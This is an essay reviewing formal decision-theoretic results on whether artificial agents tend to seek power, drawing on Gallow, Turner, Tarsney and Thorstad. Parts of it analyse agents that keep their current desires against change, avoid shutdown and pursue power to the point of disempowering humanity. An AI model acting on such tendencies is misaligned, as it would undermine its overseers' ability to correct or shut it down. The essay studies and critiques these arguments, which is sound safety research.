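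Gallow prefers grand worlds because real agents can care about their own actions. A Sia that wants to calculate the digits of π might not want to interrupt the calculation, whatever it could gain. This is a fair point, but independent utilities go much further, since they imply that we can infer nothing from how much Sia likes a prize it chose about how much it would like the same prize if it won it. For an agent that cares mainly about the prizes, "almost never" is a better estimate than 1/6.

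### How much an act leaves to chance

For the main results, Gallow assumes that each outcome's utility is independent of the others and spread symmetrically around the same average. By Proposition 3, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either act when choosing between two in a one-off decision. This result holds in both small and grand worlds, and it explains why the sure prize and the lottery tied.

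Proposition 4 covers decisions with more acts. It applies to grand worlds, and assumes that the utilities follow the same normal distribution. An act is then more likely to be best the less it leaves to chance, which Gallow measures by the magnitude of the act's probability distribution:

$$\lVert P_A \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}.$$

Here $P_A(W)$ is the probability of outcome $W$ if Sia performs act $A$. The magnitude is 1 for a sure prize, 0.71 for an even lottery over two prizes and 0.35 for an even lottery over eight. A lottery over three prizes can still leave little to chance. If their probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the magnitude is 0.90.

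The magnitude matters because it is proportional to the standard deviation, from our point of view, of the act's expected utility. A wider spread makes an act more likely to be the best and more likely to be the worst. With normal utilities, an even lottery over two prizes is better than both of two other sure prizes 30 per cent of the time, close to the 29 per cent for uniform utilities.

Proposition 5 limits how strong the bias can be. In a grand-world decision with $n$ acts, Sia chooses any given act with a probability of at least $1/2^{n-1}$. With three acts, even one that leaves almost everything to chance has at least a 25 per cent chance of being chosen, compared with a third if all were equally likely. The lottery over many prizes approached this minimum above. The bias against lotteries is real, but predictions based on it would often be wrong.

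### Choices that lead to further choices

Gallow finds a second bias, towards acts that allow more choices later. In "Take or Wait?", Sia sees a new prize each day and either takes it, which ends the game, or waits. Suppose Sia knows all five prizes in advance. A resolute Sia has five possible plans, four of which begin by waiting. A sophisticated Sia compares the first prize with the one it expects to take later, and the first is the best of the five a fifth of the time. Both therefore wait on the first day with probability 4/5.

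By the same reasoning, Sia tends to keep its present desires. Suppose it can either keep them and choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. In a grand world, "a with new desires" is a third outcome, so the choice is again between a menu of two prizes and a third sure prize. Sia keeps its desires if either of the other two outcomes is better than the third, which happens 2/3 of the time with uniform utilities.

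Sia is biased towards options that might give it more choices later, even if those choices aren't guaranteed. In the Russian roulette case from earlier, each round that Sia plays kills it with probability 1/6. Suppose the utility of each way the game might end is drawn independently from the same uniform distribution. If Sia can play only one round, it plays half the time, as proposition 3 requires. If it can play up to two rounds, it plays the first 63 per cent of the time, and if it can play up to three, 68 per cent. The safe option guarantees survival but offers no further choices, so a longer game makes Sia more willing to risk death.

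Gallow says that a resolute Sia would play more often than a sophisticated one. This assumes that the resolute Sia is equally likely to adopt any plan. In the two-round game, two of the three plans begin by playing, so she has a 67 per cent chance of playing in the first round. But if both agents maximise expected utility, they make the same first move in this game, and the chance is 63 per cent for both.

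These percentages also assume that Sia is as likely to prefer death as survival, since we know nothing about its desires. An agent that needs to be alive to get what it wants would play less often.

### Swapping the rewards

Turner and colleagues look for tendencies that don't depend on uniform or normal utilities. They work with MDPs, and describe each policy by how often it visits each state:

$$\mathbf f^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, E[\mathbf e_{s_t}].$$

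The vector $\mathbf e_{s_t}$ has a 1 for the state the agent is in at time $t$ and a 0 for every other state. A policy's visit distribution is the expected sum of these vectors, each weighted by $\gamma^t$, so it counts the expected visits to each state and gives less weight to later ones. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that starts in a hall, moves to a room at the next step and stays there makes 1 visit to the hall and 9 discounted visits to the room. The value of a policy is found by multiplying each state's discounted visits by its reward and adding the results. The visit distributions that an agent can produce from a state are therefore the options it has there, whatever the rewards are.

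The next step is to permute the rewards, which means reassigning the same rewards to different states. Suppose a left door leads to one room, and a right door leads to a choice of two. The agent stays in whichever room it enters and cares only about which room that is. If the rooms are worth 10, 5 and 0, these numbers can be assigned in six ways. The left room gets the 10 in two of them, and one of the right rooms gets it in the other four. So the right door is best for two thirds of the permutations, and this is true for any three different rewards.

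Turner and colleagues define "most" by counting permutations of reward functions. One quantity is at least as large as another for most reward functions if, for every starting reward function, at least as many of its permutations make the first quantity strictly larger as make it strictly smaller. Equal counts are enough. They apply the same test to probability distributions over reward functions. Every permutation counts equally, although they acknowledge that some may be likelier than others in practice.

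Proposition 6.9 applies this to the choice between two actions. Suppose that by swapping pairs of states, we can turn every visit distribution available after action $a'$ into one available after action $a$. Then $a$ offers a copy of everything that $a'$ offers, and perhaps more. The proposition has two parts:

- If the agent can't return to its starting state after $a'$, then for most reward distributions $a$ leads to at least as much POWER, the average optimal value over possible goals.
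- If the agent can reach the states beyond $a$ and $a'$ only by taking one of those actions (or an equivalent one) at the start, then for most reward distributions $a$ is at least as likely as $a'$ to be optimal.

The proof generalises the two-door example. Whenever the left door is better, swapping the left room's reward with that of a room on the right makes the right door better. Different permutations of the rewards that favour the left door lead to different permutations that favour the right, so at least as many permutations favour the right door as the left.

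The tendency can disappear if the agent is short-sighted. Suppose each door first opens onto a separate hall with its own reward. At $\gamma = 0$, the agent compares only the halls' rewards, so if all rewards are independent and uniform, it is equally likely to choose either door. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the halls' rewards have less effect on the choice, and the probability of choosing the right door rises to 2/3. Both results satisfy the proposition, since "at least as likely" includes a tie.

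### When noise spoils the match

Proposition 6.9 requires one set of visit distributions to contain an exact copy of another, a symmetry that Turner and colleagues describe as hard to satisfy. Another of their theorems, which covers agents that care only about long-run average reward, requires a match only between the patterns of states in which the agent can end up. It therefore applies to more environments, but irregular randomness can break that match too.

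Noise causes no problem if it affects every door in the same way. If each door sends the agent to the wrong room 10 per cent of the time, swapping the rooms swaps the errors as well. But suppose the left door leads to one room for certain, and the right door leads to a choice between two lotteries over the same ten rooms, with slightly different odds. The right door offers more choices, but swapping rooms can't turn a certain outcome into a lottery, so neither door's options contain a copy of the other's.

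This example shows no general tendency. Having two choices adds little when both leave the outcome almost entirely to chance. If an agent dislikes one of the eleven rooms and likes the rest equally, the left door is better in ten of the eleven possible cases, because both lotteries carry some risk of the bad room whenever it is one of the ten on the right. If an agent likes only one room and is indifferent between the others, the right door is better in ten of the eleven cases.

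### Beyond optimal policies

The permutation argument doesn't require the agent to be optimal. Turner and Tadepalli show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that being retargetable is enough, meaning that permuting the agent's settings, such as its rewards, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If $n$ suitable permutations redirect the agent to the larger set for every setting that leads to the smaller one, then at least $n$ times as many settings favour the larger set as favour the smaller. An agent that makes the same move whatever its settings isn't retargetable.

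One example is the first move in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, which has five possible actions. For any reward function with one best action, four times as many of its permutations favour another action as favour "down". The same is true of each of the other actions, so this result is evidence against predicting any particular action, but it reveals little about which actions bring power.

The argument also applies whenever an agent maximises expected utility over finitely many lotteries, even without rewards or an MDP. Relabelling the outcomes in a ranking that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms permutes the corresponding utilities, so the share of relabelled rankings that favour the larger set equals the share of permuted utility functions that do. Knowing only that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms can therefore still tell us something about what it will do.

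How much it tells us depends on what the agent's utilities are about. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons three times. If it presses "left" first, its screen breaks and stays blank. If it presses "right" first, the screen shows each later press. With random utilities that treat all outcomes alike and never tie, the probability that the agent keeps the screen working is:

| What the agent has preferences about | Outcomes after "left" | Outcomes after "right" | Probability of "right" |
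|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the screen shows | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| The last thing the screen shows | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| The whole history, including its own presses | 4 | 4 | 50% |

The bias disappears in the last row because the agent can still press buttons after the screen breaks, and it may prefer one pointless sequence of presses to another. If an agent can have any preference at all over whole histories of actions and observations, we cannot predict what it will do from coherence alone. We also need some reason to think that it cares more about results than about its own movements.

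### Comparing whole sets of lotteries

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, develops a more general version for decision trees. He assumes that the distribution of the agent's utilities is symmetric across outcomes, that it rules out no pattern of utilities, and that the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. The utilities needn't be independent or follow a distribution of any particular shape.

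In this framework an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, as the owner of the three-prize menu can compared with the owner of the machine. Tarsney compares the sets of available lotteries in four ways:

| How the larger set relates to the smaller | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| It contains the smaller set and something more | More likely the larger |
| It contains the smaller set entirely in its interior | Almost certainly the larger |
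| It contains a relabelled copy of the smaller set and something more | At least as likely the larger |
| It contains a relabelled copy entirely in its interior | More likely the larger |

The second relation guarantees the choice because the agent can improve on any lottery in the smaller set. Any owner of the machine who prefers one prize to another would be better off if they could move even one percentage point of probability from any prize to any other.

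The third relation is weaker because the extra options may be useless. In Tarsney's example, the first branch gives the first, second and third outcomes with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The second branch offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the first branch into one of the options on the second. An agent that prefers the first outcome to the second takes the first branch, and an agent with the opposite preference takes the second. The two preferences are equally likely, so the additional option doesn't make the second branch more likely to be chosen.

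Tarsney also uses the choice between a menu of two prizes and an even lottery over two others as an example where the agent favours the larger set but might still take the smaller. He leaves calculations with uniform utilities to later research. For this choice, that calculation gives the 17/24 above.

Because these sets include mixtures, noise is a smaller obstacle than in the MDP version. Suppose one action leads to a 70:30 lottery over two states, and another leads to a choice between 60:40 and 80:20 lotteries over two other states. Turner and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, so neither 60:40 nor 80:20 is a copy of 70:30. An agent that can choose between the two by tossing a fair coin gets exactly 70:30. The earlier example with ten noisy rooms remains a problem, since no mixture of its lotteries makes an outcome certain.

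Tarsney proves that no ranking of all decision trees by power can predict a random agent's choices from these assumptions alone. Suppose one branch lets the agent rule out any one of ten outcomes and then draws evenly from the other nine. The other branch lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest. An easily pleased agent, which values one outcome at 0 and the others at 1, has an expected value of 1 from the first branch and 11/12 from the second. A hard-to-please agent, which values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, has an expected value of 1/9 from the first and 1/4 from the second. Which branch a random agent is more likely to take depends on which type of agent is more common.

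The same distinction breaks the tie between a sure prize and an even lottery over two others. If only one of the three outcomes is worth having, and it is equally likely to be any of them, the lottery is better twice as often as the sure prize because it includes two outcomes. If only one is bad, the sure prize is better twice as often as the lottery. Gallow excludes both cases in proposition 3 by assuming that utilities are symmetric around their average.

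### From tendencies to catastrophe

These results matter outside decision theory because of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom argued that some things, such as survival and resources, are useful for so many goals that intelligent agents are likely to pursue them whatever they ultimately want. Some researchers conclude from this that a very capable AI system would by default try to take power from humanity.

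Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides the thesis into three increasingly strong claims: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The theorems partly bridge the gap between the first two claims, since they are about which action is best for an agent and not just what would be useful to it, but they don't establish the third.

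Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad objects that they prove something closer to a tendency to avoid shutdown, and that this tendency matters mainly if an AI system is already pursuing something harmful. The objection is correct, but avoiding shutdown would still be serious, because shutting down a misbehaving system is an obvious safeguard.

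An agent can gain options without reducing people's options. Gallow points out that a world without humans might offer Sia fewer choices, because other agents force it to make decisions. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for, so each has complete power over the pizza without reducing the others' power. He thinks power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves open exactly when an agent would gain by disempowering others.

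Thorstad's second objection is that the predicted tendency may be easy to remove. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If the agent could settle in any of 97 Dreamland states or 3 ordinary ones, with rewards assigned at random and no state favoured, it would settle in Dreamland 97 per cent of the time. A defender can reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between Dreamland states such as counting one sheep and counting another. Thorstad accepts this, but says that it also undermines the original argument, because we can then infer little from shutdown being a single state.

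This seems to be his strongest objection. In the earlier example, splitting a room into red and blue versions raised POWER, and here splitting a state into copies changes the predicted choice. The theorems require a division into states that matches what the agent cares about. A defender could argue that being active allows more results that differ in ways an agent might value. That is plausible for many goals, but it is a claim about goals and doesn't follow from the number of states.

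Thorstad also questions what we can learn about an actual agent by permuting its goals. Someone who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could in theory have had these values the other way round, but that doesn't make their actual values a matter of luck. Adding blackmail and murder to their options wouldn't make them more likely to commit a crime. Likewise, if an AI system learns its values reasonably well, they may be nowhere near most of their permutations.

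Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They note that designers try to specify good rewards, but warn that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. Turner later argued in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* that every such result depends on assumptions about an AI system's goals and how it turns them into plans. The world determines which plans are possible and how much success a safe plan gives up, but whether the system accepts that loss depends on how it chooses between plans.

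A commenter on Turner's post replied that counting can still be a good first explanation. If someone closes a door between two containers of gas, we can expect roughly half of the gas on each side, because very few arrangements of the particles are lopsided. A device that tracked every particle could produce a different result, but that possibility alone doesn't make the prediction unreasonable. The analogy supports counting where nothing selects between the possibilities. But training selects between goals, so whether the analogy holds depends on how reliably training selects good ones, which the theorems don't address.

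Tarsney replies in part to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He thinks the thesis is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. An expected utility maximiser can be in no better position, so it may accept large risks to get there. The thesis may predict little about an agent with many rivals, for which seeking power has significant downsides and closes off other attractive options. Tarsney also notes that even a 50 per cent chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be alarming. He would most like to know how likely an agent is to seek power when it has little chance of success and failure would be very bad for it.

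Uniform utilities give a rough idea. Suppose an agent can accept a sure outcome, or make an attempt that has a 10 per cent chance of letting it choose any of 100 other outcomes. If failure leads to one more outcome with a random utility, the agent makes the attempt with probability

$$0.1 \times \tfrac{100}{101} + 0.9 \times \tfrac12 \approx 0.55.$$

If failure always has a utility of 0, the probability falls to about 0.10. Reducing the prize from 100 outcomes to 10 lowers these figures only to 0.54 and 0.09. In this model, how the agent values failure affects the probability far more than the number of options it could gain.
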